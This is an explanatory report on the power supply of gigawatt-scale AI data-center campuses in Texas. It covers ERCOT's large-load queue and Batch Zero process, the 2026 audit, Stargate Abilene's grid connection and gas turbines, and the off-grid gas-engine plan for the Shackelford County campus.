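# Gigawatt AI Data-Center Campuses on the Texas Grid: Stargate Abilene and Its Successors

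## How a large data center gets electricity in Texas

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies that train and run large AI models need more servers than one building can hold, so they build campuses of several data centers on one site. Some of the largest campuses in the world are running or being built in Texas. The best known is Stargate Abilene, which the developer Crusoe built and where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips. Two later Texas sites also carry the Stargate name, and other campuses are under construction at Goodnight, Haskell and Childress.

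A campus of this kind can draw a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid serving most of the state, gives a rule of thumb that 75 MW can power 18,750 homes during peak hours (ERCOT, 2026), so a gigawatt could power about 250,000. Developers can put up the buildings faster than anyone can normally deliver that much electricity to one site, and this explains much of the design of these campuses.

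### ERCOT and its boundaries

ERCOT balances supply and demand from minute to minute, plans the high-voltage network and operates the wholesale electricity market. It owns no power plants or lines. Utilities such as Oncor and AEP Texas own the lines, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), the state regulator, oversees ERCOT. ERCOT's share of the state's electric load is roughly 90%, according to *Gina Hinojosa puts ERCOT on notice as Texas braces for winter* (Radcliffe, 2026).

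The mainland United States has three main grids: one in the east, one in the west, and ERCOT's. Within each, all the generators turn in step. ERCOT trades power with its neighbors only through a few direct-current links, which are small relative to Texas demand. Texas keeps its grid separate mostly for legal reasons. In 1935 Congress gave federal regulators authority over electricity sold and transmitted across state lines, and Texas utilities kept their lines inside the state to avoid that regulation. As a result, the legislature and the PUC can rewrite the rules for connecting a data center largely on their own, as they did twice in 2025 and 2026. But the separation also means Texas can import little power when it runs short, as it did during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when millions of Texans lost heat and power for long stretches.

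ERCOT does not cover all of Texas. El Paso is on the western grid, and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas are on the eastern grid. Texas also ran ERCOT lines into the Panhandle to collect wind power, so a developer there may find ERCOT or the eastern grid nearby.

### Measuring a campus

An announced "gigawatt" can refer to IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. If that overhead adds 30% to IT power, a campus with 1 GW of facility power has about 770 MW for its computers.

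Neither figure measures computing capacity, since newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts measure that in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit performance of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, so a newer chip with twice that peak counts as two. The unit does not account for how much the owner actually uses the chips.

### Three ways to supply a campus

The first option is a grid connection. The developer applies to the local utility, and engineers study whether the network can carry the new demand without overloading lines or destabilizing the voltage. The utility then builds a substation to lower the voltage for the site, and often has to reinforce lines farther away. The studies take months, or longer if engineers must repeat them. Manufacturers of large transformers and circuit breakers have long backlogs. A new transmission line is usually the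 slowest part, because the utility needs a route, approval from the Public Utility Commission and rights to the land before construction starts.

A developer can instead rely on power plants at the campus that serve it directly, an arrangement the industry calls "behind the meter". In Texas these plants usually burn natural gas. The developer must then wait for manufacturers to deliver turbines or engines, for a pipeline company to bring enough gas to the site, and for the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue air permits. Large turbines are the hardest machines to get quickly. Smaller turbines and piston engines are easier to obtain, but a campus needs many of them. An off-grid campus, which has no connection to the public grid, also needs spare generators because it has no other source of power when one fails. It avoids most of the process described below, since such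 sites "would generally fall outside ERCOT's interconnection process", according to ERCOT (2026), though they may have to register with the PUC. Plans for the later Stargate sites include off-grid gas engines.

Many developers combine a grid connection with on-site generation, as Crusoe did at Abilene with a gas plant. The campus can start on whichever source is ready first, and each can back up the other. However, the developer has to pay for both and get approvals for both.

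### Senate Bill 6

Until 2025, a company could request a very large grid connection in Texas at little cost. Senate Bill 6, which the legislature passed that year, made these requests more expensive and gave the state more control after the connection is made. The law applies to "large loads", defined as customers seeking 75 MW or more at one site, and allows the Public Utility Commission (PUC) to set a lower threshold.

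An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the first screening study, show that it controls the land, and put up money or security as evidence that it intends to build. It must also disclose what backup generators it will have and whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop this one. The disclosure of duplicate requests addresses the common practice of applying in several places for one project and keeping whichever site gets power first.

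Utilities have turned these terms into checklists. AEP Texas asks for proof of financial capability, upfront construction funding, an ERCOT study fee, proof of site control, and disclosure of overlapping requests and intended generation, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. In its first-quarter 2026 results, the company reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that met the Act's terms, 88% of them data centers. AEP cautions that the timing depends on the availability of resources.

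The Act also requires that utilities be able to cut off large loads first when ERCOT runs so short of power that it must order blackouts. The switching equipment must be in place before a site connects. This requirement applies only to loads that connect after December 31, 2025, which gives campuses already on the grid by then a lasting advantage over later ones. In an emergency, ERCOT may also direct large sites with substantial backup generation to run it or to reduce demand. A new large load needs the PUC's approval before it can take power directly from an existing power plant on the grid, a rule aimed at deals that would take supply away from everyone else.

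### The large-load queue

ERCOT keeps a list of large loads that have asked to connect. In mid-2026 this large-load queue held more than 438 GW of proposed demand, nearly 90% of it from data centers. That was about five times ERCOT's record peak demand of 85.5 GW, set on August 10, 2023. By August 3, 2026, the queue had grown to more than 1,800 projects and 474 GW, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026).

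Nobody involved expects Texas to build all this. To join the queue, a company had only to fill out an information form, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*. Matthew Boms of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, a trade group, told Cobler that speculators had taken places in line without doing the work to finance a data center or get it approved. Developers who apply at several sites for one project inflate the count further. ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026, which Data Center Frontier summarized, gives a better idea of how much is real:

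| Stage, April 2026 (ERCOT figures) | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 | 1% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Almost three-quarters of the demand came from projects with no engineering study on file. Only the 9.1 GW in the bottom two rows had met every requirement, and it includes cryptocurrency mines and factories as well as AI campuses.

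The inflated queue also distorts grid planning, because ERCOT bases its plans partly on it. In April 2026 ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 367.8 GW, more than four times the record, with over 250 GW coming from large loads. ERCOT does not stand by that forecast. It considered scaling the requests down to match the share of earlier projects that had materialized as promised, but recommended instead that planners count only the loads that qualified for its new group study.

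### Batch Zero

The older method was to study each large load separately. It suited a queue of 40 or 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 alone. Every new project near an existing applicant changed the flows on the local lines and could invalidate that applicant's just-completed study. Engineers then had to redo the study, and another new project could invalidate it again.

Under its replacement process, ERCOT studies large loads together, starting with a first group called Batch Zero. ERCOT's board adopted the rules for this five-step process on June 2, 2026, and the PUC approved them on June 18.

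1. Projects of 75 MW or more submit their existing studies and a dynamic model, which is a simulation of how the site's equipment reacts to disturbances on the grid.
2. ERCOT sorts them. "Base load" projects have finished enough earlier work to keep the capacity it gave them. "Studied load" projects have done part of the work and compete for what remains. The rest must wait for a later batch.
3. ERCOT models all the admitted projects at once, on the network as it should look in 2032, and the utilities propose upgrades where lines or equipment would overload.
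4. Each studied load receives an allocation, which may be all it asked for, part of it, or a place in a later batch.
5. Developers post financial security and prove control of their sites, after which ERCOT publishes a final transmission plan.

The dynamic models matter because a data center can endanger the grid by switching off. When voltage dips briefly, a campus's protective equipment may move all its servers to backup power almost instantly, leaving generators across Texas producing more power than is needed. In June 2026 ERCOT reported that four groups of large loads could together drop more than 3.2 GW in this way during a single disturbance. It has proposed stricter requirements, including checking the models against tests on real hardware.

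Two optional routes in the new rules let campuses connect earlier if they limit their use of the network. The first lets a site with its own power plant count that plant against the transmission capacity it needs. A hypothetical 1 GW campus that can generate 600 MW would then need only about 400 MW of transmission capacity. The second lets a site draw some power before the utility finishes the upgrades if ERCOT can automatically turn down the site's consumption whenever nearby lines become congested. This route is more demanding for an AI company, which loses expensive computing time whenever ERCOT turns its campus down.

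On July 28, 2026, ERCOT counted about 205 GW of requested demand as eligible for Batch Zero. Another 315 projects, totaling about 274 GW, were ineligible because they had no qualifying study, and 47 more, totaling about 20 GW, because they had not submitted a dynamic model by July 10. These requirements excluded more than half of the requested demand, but the eligible portion was still more than twice the record peak. Oncor executives told analysts in August that their territory alone had about 44 GW of qualifying projects, according to Utility Dive.

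### The 2026 pause and audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to data-center approvals until ERCOT and the PUC had audited every data center in the queue. ERCOT had been due to tell applicants four days later how it had classified them. Abbott wanted developers to disclose who owned each project, what tax breaks it would receive, how much power and water it would use, how it would cool its servers, whether it would generate its own electricity and what it would do for its neighbors. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that projects that failed to comply could lose access to the grid. Abbott said he acted because some data centers had ignored an earlier PUC survey of their water and power use.

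The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That 49.8 GW is about a tenth of the queue, but more than eight times the large loads drawing power in April.

Developers did not know at first what the audit would involve or how long it would take. On August 20, ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUC that staff were still drafting the request for information and that further rounds might follow in October and November (Utility Dive, 2026). ERCOT would also review the community impact of smaller sites, down to 25 MW. The survey would go to more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT published its community-impact questions on September 18 (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit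 is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*).

The halt and the audit applied even to projects that needed only final approval to energize. Seely described 17 such large loads, mostly data centers, that had planned to start up before the end of 2026. Together they would reach 6.6 GW of peak demand over about five years, more than all the large loads then running.

Batch Zero itself continued provisionally. ERCOT sent utilities its classifications on September 3, and projects had three business days to dispute theirs, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Every admission was conditional, and a project might still have to pass verification or correct its model data, according to ERCOT's notice. Studied loads have no allocations yet, and ERCOT has conceded that it will miss its April 9, 2027, deadline for the study that would set them. Before the halt,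 ERCOT planned to open applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027 and publish the final transmission plan that fall.

Seely's target for filing the audit was December 10, 2026. It had not appeared by December 7, when *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (The Dallas Focal, 2026), an article from a small local news site, said it was due later that week. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reported that state environmental regulators had ended their part of the halt and were again reviewing data center permits by November 18. Their earlier pause shows that the state can also delay developers who generate power on site, because a gas plant needs an air permit even though it needs no place in ERCOT's queue.

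Greg Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, will be the one to act on the findings. Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative from Austin, won the governorship on November 3 with 56% of the vote (Radcliffe 2026, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*) and takes office in January 2027. During the campaign she promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for Texans (Bickerton 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). The legislature also meets in January, so approvals could remain on hold into the new year (Foxhall 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). Hinojosa wants data-center companies to hire union labor and give up nondisclosure agreements, but as of early December she had not published a full plan for ERCOT.

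## Stargate Abilene: a grid connection with a gas plant beside it

Stargate Abilene has eight data-center buildings on a 1,100-acre campus outside Abilene, in West Texas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated its IT power at 824 MW in November 2026 and ranked it third among the world's known AI data centers by power and second by computing capacity. Crusoe says the campus gets its power mainly from the ERCOT grid. A gas plant beside the buildings could supply about 30% of the power the campus needs at full load.

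### The companies and the site

Lancium, a Texas energy company, provides the land and the grid connection. Crusoe, which used to mine cryptocurrency, develops the data centers. It owns them jointly with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026). Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses them to train and run its models.

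The site was first planned as a cryptocurrency mine, and its developers turned to AI after ChatGPT's success (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). It already had a 200 MW substation from 2022, so Crusoe could connect its first buildings to the grid without waiting for a new one. The area also has many wind farms. When Crusoe and Lancium announced their agreement, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, cited Lancium's renewable-energy plans as a reason for choosing the site (EnergyCapital HTX).

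### Construction and capacity

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024. Oracle started delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and the first building was fully running by about September 26, 2025, about 16 months after work began. The table is based on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. All its dates are Epoch's estimates except September 10, 2026, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, to its customer.

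| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite image; Crusoe's announcement four days later |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a state building filing |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | A month's allowance after an Oracle post |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
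| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | The pace of earlier buildings |

Each building has 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so a building has the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s and the campus about 1.02 million. Epoch puts the capital cost of the campus at $31.2 billion.

Epoch AI estimates facility power at 147 MW per building, or about 1.2 GW for all eight. In that estimate, cooling and other overhead add 43% to the power the computers use. The cooling system recirculates its water and gives off heat through air-cooled chillers. This saves water but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in a Texas summer. The 1.2 GW figure is a peak. Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity, which for Abilene would be roughly 700 to 950 MW.

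### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a clue to the power of the computers inside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts count the cooling units in satellite images and the fans on each unit, of which Abilene's chillers have 24. They then estimate the capacity of one unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

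IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The last term is there because the chillers also remove heat from lights and power supplies. Where Epoch knows how many chips a building holds, it prefers a second formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers other computing equipment. To get facility power, Epoch multiplies IT power by a further overhead factor, usually 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

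The cooling method could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the method's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Abilene's IT power is better established than its facility power. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which matches Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings. For facility power, Epoch had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and chose 147. The full range would put the campus total between 1.1 and 1.5 GW.

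The start dates are the weakest part of the estimate, because a building can look finished from above long before its computers are running. Epoch's analysts look for chillers, construction equipment and parked cars in overhead images, and compare what they see with state filings. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives a completion date of March 21, 2026, for Building 3, at a cost of $292 million. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from March 24. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as running, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, the equivalent of two buildings. Epoch then moved the start date for the other two to May 23, which halved its April count.

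The November estimate for Building 8 could also be too early. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch assumed that Building 3 started running seven months after that, in April, and so expected Building 8 to start in early November. With the revised date of May 23, Building 3 took nearly eight months, which would put Building 8 in the second half of November. Crusoe's own target was the end of 2026, later than either estimate.

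### Two substations and ten turbines

The 200 MW substation, expanded by its owner in 2024, served the first buildings. A second one, rated at 1 GW, looked nearly finished in mid-January 2026 and complete by late July. Together they can handle 1.2 GW, about the facility power of the whole campus, although the lines behind a substation or the terms of a grid connection may allow less. In May 2025 the developers said in promotional material that they had contracts for 1.2 GW by the end of that year, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. Because the larger substation was unfinished at the end of 2025, some of the campus may fall under Senate Bill 6's rule on cutting off large loads first in an emergency.

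The gas plant stands next to Building 2. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), a permit document by Crusoe's environmental consultant, lists five 38 MW Titan 350 turbines and five 34.1 MW LM2500 turbines, for a total of 360.5 MW. Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines makes the Titan, and GE Vernova makes the LM2500, which is derived from a jet engine. All ten are simple-cycle machines, which release their hot exhaust instead of using it to make steam and generate more power. They burn more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant but are quicker to install and start. Crusoe built the plant in 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026, according to satellite analysis in *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

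The site also has 62 emergency diesel generators with a combined capacity of about 170 MW. If the grid failed, the turbines and diesels together could supply about 530 MW, less than half the campus's peak demand, so much of the computing would have to stop.

### Bridge, primary or backup supply

In January 2025 DatacenterDynamics reported that the permit application described the turbines as providing "primary and backup power" for use on site only. Crusoe expected each turbine to run up to 8,760 hours a year, or every hour of the year, and limited the diesel generators to 100 or 150 hours. But Crusoe has also said that the campus connects directly to the ERCOT grid and draws primarily on the region's renewable energy. Oracle has called the gas plant a backup source, and Crusoe told Floodlight in 2026 that the turbines would provide only backup power.

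These statements can all be true, because an air permit limits how much a plant may run, and developers have good reason to request more hours than they expect to need. The plant's size is better evidence of its role. A drawing in the application shows the GE turbines feeding Building 1 and the Solar turbines feeding Building 2. The two buildings need about 294 MW at peak, so the plant could have run both without the grid. The drawing also includes a power feed from Lancium, which suggests that Crusoe planned for both sources from the start.

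The turbines probably did serve as a bridge for a time. The old substation could not quite supply the first two buildings at peak demand, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." Floodlight's thermal camera recorded at least one turbine running in late March 2026, and in April Epoch described the supply as a mix of gas and grid power. Cleanview suggests that Crusoe used gas for early training work, which can tolerate interruptions better than serving users can, and planned to keep the turbines as backup once the full grid connection was ready.

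Gas cannot be the main supply now. The old substation and the gas plant together provide about 560 MW, while six buildings need about 880 MW at full load and eight need 1.2 GW, most of which has to come through the new substation. Crusoe's description of the campus as grid-powered therefore fits the installed equipment, although the permit would let Crusoe run the turbines all year if gas became cheaper than grid power.

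A later application also points to a backup role. The campus's owners' association wants permission to burn diesel in the five GE turbines for up to 200 hours a year each, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182267. If the gas supply failed, as it might in a severe winter storm, stored diesel would run those turbines for about eight days.

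### Air permits and the neighbors

A major new source of air pollution normally needs a major permit, which involves an environmental review and a chance for the public to comment. Crusoe instead used two kinds of minor permit that don't require public notice, a "standard permit" for the turbines and a "permit by rule" for the diesel generators. Together they allow more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,000 tons of other harmful pollutants a year, according to Floodlight.

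The campus also needs a federal operating permit, because its potential emissions of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds each exceed 100 tons a year. TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* covers all ten turbines and 62 generators. This permit governs how the plant operates, and Crusoe applied for it in January 2025, when construction was already under way.

In 2025 Crusoe applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight that all the equipment should have gone into one application. He said splitting it could violate EPA policies that require regulators to assess a project as a whole. That depends on what Crusoe intended when it applied for the first turbines. James Doty, who spent nearly 30 years at TCEQ, doubts that the company decided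 to expand at the last minute. Crusoe's orders give his doubt some support. It bought 10 turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, far more than the five at Abilene, but it did not say where the others would go, and it has other campuses to supply. TCEQ replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

The plant is about 500 yards from the home of Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran who says she learned of the project only after construction began. Garcia complains of dust, trash and traffic, and worries about how more turbines would affect her health. She put the house up for sale but received no offers. Her neighbor Paul Daniel, 81, has lived in his house for 44 years and planned to leave it to his children. He told Floodlight that the campus had badly reduced the house's value, according to The Texas Tribune's version of the story,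 *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026).

Crusoe replied that it takes "quality-of-life concerns seriously" and that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements. Garcia said the developers had never contacted her. Crusoe (2026) expects the first eight buildings to bring in tax revenue equal to up to 32% of the property tax revenue in the city's 2025 budget. Most of the benefit goes to the city and county as a whole, but the noise, traffic and fumes affect the few people next door.

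### The expansion OpenAI dropped

In September 2025 the Stargate companies announced a possible expansion of about 600 MW at Abilene, according to The Manila Times' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* (2026). Other accounts give 800 MW, or a total of 2.1 GW for the enlarged site. The companies never signed a lease for the expansion. They abandoned the plan in March 2026 after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026).

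Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". It pointed out that the eight original buildings were on schedule and that its wider agreement with OpenAI for 4.5 GW across several sites still stood, but neither point contradicted the report. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, confirmed that the company had considered expanding Abilene further but decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

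Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives two other explanations. One is that a winter storm disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days. Better equipment could fix that problem, so it would be a weak reason to give up a site. The other comes from the news site The Information, which reported that the real reason was the wait for power, which was still about a year away for the expansion. By then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, and a building full of Blackwell chips would be out of date when it opened.

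The power delay is plausible, because the next tenant's schedule is at least as long. But it does not fully explain the decision, since OpenAI could have waited and installed Rubin chips at Abilene if the lease allowed it. The delay probably mattered because OpenAI had other sites to choose from and Oracle already had more than $100 billion of debt, so neither had much reason to pay for a building without power.

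Other companies wanted the site. Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold it and tried to interest Meta in it, partly to keep out its rival AMD's chips.

### Microsoft's campus next door

On March 27, 2026, Crusoe announced that it would build the new campus for Microsoft. Plans call for two buildings, each with 336 MW of IT power, more than three times as much as each of the first eight. Crusoe puts the site at 900 MW, which would bring all of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* listed the site as under construction on July 25, 2026, and projected 672 MW of IT power and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents by the last quarter of 2027. Newer chips would give the site almost 80% more computing per megawatt than the first eight buildings.

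The first gas plant can supply less than a third of its campus's power, but Crusoe plans a 900 MW plant with batteries that could power Microsoft's whole site. Crusoe says the plant will "support grid resilience", which suggests some connection to the grid, but a plant of this size would let Microsoft start without waiting for a large allocation under Batch Zero.

Crusoe still needs an air permit, and its pending application appears to be for this plant, although Crusoe filed it before Microsoft took the site. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists 1,398 MW of planned gas turbines, which matches 41 turbines the size of the LM2500. The draft permit is for 1,330 MW, according to Deceleration's *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026). Both figures are well above 900 MW, probably because a plant that powers a whole campus needs spare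 turbines for breakdowns, maintenance and hot days, when turbines produce less. The expansion could emit nearly 6.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than four times what the existing permits allow. Crusoe's application listed 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182126.

TCEQ will hold a public meeting in Abilene on December 21, 2026. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) estimated that the state could approve another 6 to 10 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers before Greg Abbott leaves office on January 19. If Crusoe's permit is not among them, Gina Hinojosa's promised moratorium could delay it. The schedule is already tight, because Crusoe took 13 months to build its first ten turbines at Abilene and mid-2027 is only about six months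 away. Crusoe could open the first building with part of the plant, but it would still have to build much faster than last time or draw some power from the grid.

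## The Shackelford and Milam County Stargate sites: campuses that build their own power

At Abilene, Crusoe could start with a substation already on the site. Vantage Data Centers, which is building the second Texas Stargate campus about 20 km away in Shackelford County, plans to run it without the public grid. In Milam County, northeast of Austin, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy plans new solar panels and batteries for a campus that will probably also draw on the grid. Neither the Shackelford nor the Milam campus was running by late 2026.

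### Shackelford County: an off-grid campus

Vantage plans ten single-story buildings on 1,200 acres at the Shackelford campus, which it calls "Frontier", and says the campus will have 1.4 GW of IT power. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated facility power at about 2 GW, allowing for hot summers and a water-saving cooling system like Abilene's. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, updated in July 2026, projects about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at a capital cost of $53 billion. That is three and a half times Abilene's computing capacity with 70% more IT power, because Oracle is expected to install newer Nvidia chips.

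Gas engines on the site are to supply all the electricity. There are no public plans for a grid connection, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*. VoltaGrid, an on-site gas power company, will build and run the plant, and the pipeline company Energy Transfer will supply the gas.

### How a gas-engine microgrid works

A microgrid is a small electrical network with its own generators. At Shackelford, the generators are driven by reciprocating engines, which work like truck engines. Gas burns in cylinders and pushes pistons, which turn a shaft connected to a generator. VoltaGrid's permit summary, published by TCEQ, also describes heaters and catalysts. Gas cools when it leaves a high-pressure pipeline, so the heaters warm it before it reaches the engines. The catalysts remove much of the nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from the exhaust.

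The engines all feed the same network, and controllers start or stop some of them as the campus's demand changes. An off-grid plant has little room for error in doing this. If thousands of chips pause at once and demand falls by 100 MW, the change barely affects ERCOT's grid, but at Shackelford the same drop would be a twentieth of the campus's peak demand. Training runs constantly cause swings like this, faster than any engine can follow, so many developers add batteries, which respond in milliseconds and give the engines a few seconds to adjust.

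The plant also needs a way to restart after a blackout, since it cannot draw power from the grid. VoltaGrid plans 20 diesel generators for this, enough for two in each of the plant's ten "power blocks". A diesel starts the first gas engine in a block, which can then help start the others. The diesels total only about 30 MW, so they could not keep the computers running if the gas supply failed.

### Why hundreds of engines

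Utilities normally choose large combined-cycle turbines for a plant of this size, but some buyers must wait until the early 2030s for one, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 report by Cleanview chief executive Michael Thomas on data centers that build their own power plants. Only one of the 59 projects he reviewed planned to use such turbines.

Small engines also reduce the cost of spare capacity. If a 2 GW campus runs on 400 MW turbines, one breakdown removes a fifth of its supply, and the developer needs a spare 400 MW turbine to cover for it. Losing a 5 MW engine removes only a quarter of one percent. Operators can also switch engines off when the load falls, whereas a large turbine would have to run at partial power, which wastes fuel.

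Engines use more fuel than a combined-cycle plant, but the extra cost is small compared with the data center's revenue. Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10–12 million per megawatt a year. One Shackelford building, with 140 MW of IT power, would therefore bring in about $1.4–1.7 billion a year. If gas costs $3 per million British thermal units (Btu) and the engines need about 8 million Btu per megawatt-hour, the gas to run that building at full load for a year would cost about $42 million. A combined-cycle plant might save a fifth of that, which is less than three days of the building's revenue.

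The emissions are a more serious concern. VoltaGrid applied to emit up to 10.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than one and a half times as much as the planned gas plant for Abilene's expansion. It proposed 570 tons of nitrogen oxides, less than the 760 tons in Crusoe's application, although the Shackelford plant would have nearly twice the capacity.

### What the permit allows

Texas issued the current permit on November 19, 2026, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*. It allows up to 620 engines made by the Austrian company Jenbacher, in two sizes:

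250 engines × 3.22 MW = 805 MW

370 engines × 4.80 MW = 1,776 MW

The engines have a total capacity of about 2.58 GW, 29% more than the 2 GW Epoch estimates the campus needs. About 480 average engines running at full power could supply that, leaving 140 spare.

Some of the 140 engines cover breakdowns and maintenance. VoltaGrid's first permit for the site covered 210 engines, 197 for main supply and 13 for backup, according to ConstructionOwners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* (2025). At the same ratio, about 38 of the 620 engines would be backups. Much of the remaining surplus probably lets the operator run engines below full power, so they can respond when demand jumps. The 2.58 GW figure also includes electricity that the plant's own pumps and fans use. The permit sets a maximum, and VoltaGrid may install fewer engines.

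The first permit, for 709 MW, would have covered about a third of the campus. Texas can authorize smaller plants under a standard permit within weeks, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*. Watchdogs quoted by The Texas Tribune criticize data-center developers for a "small first, big later" strategy that leaves projects well advanced before the public can comment on their full size. VoltaGrid received its smaller permit before its larger one, and Crusoe's applications at Abilene followed the same order.

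The new permit protects the project from a change of policy. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has said she cannot stop data centers that already have permits. The state's two-month pause in permitting may not have delayed the campus, since the first permit allowed enough engines for three buildings.

### Oracle's order from VoltaGrid

News reports often mention another figure, 2.3 GW, alongside the Shackelford permit. This is the size of an order Oracle announced in October 2025 for VoltaGrid equipment at its AI data centers across Texas. Jenbacher's parent company, INNIO, described the order as 92 "power racks" of 25 MW each and its largest contract ever. According to an Oracle fact sheet, Shackelford will use Jenbacher engines, so much of the order is probably meant for that campus. The 2.3 GW therefore overlaps with the permit's 2.58 GW, and the two should not be added. Neither figure shows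 how much has been installed, because the order covers what Oracle has arranged to buy and the permit covers what VoltaGrid may run at one site.

### Shackelford in late 2026

Vantage and Oracle said that the first building would come online in the second half of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that target. A state building filing gives February 15, 2027, as the completion date for construction, and in July 2026 Epoch AI expected the building to be running six months after that:

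| Epoch AI's estimate, July 2026 | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 1 | 140 MW | 308,000 |
| November 2027 | 3 | 420 MW | 925,000 |
| May 2028 | 7 | 980 MW | 2,375,000 |
| November 2028 | 10 | 1,400 MW | 3,623,000 |

Six months may be too cautious, because Epoch dates the start of Building 3 at Abilene to only two months after the building's completion date in the state filing. The same gap at Shackelford would mean a start in April 2027. Cleanview based its estimate on Abilene's construction time and expected first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027.

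Vantage had promised "delivery" in late 2026, which Epoch AI took to mean handing the finished building to the tenant, before the computers are running. A February completion date would miss even that target.

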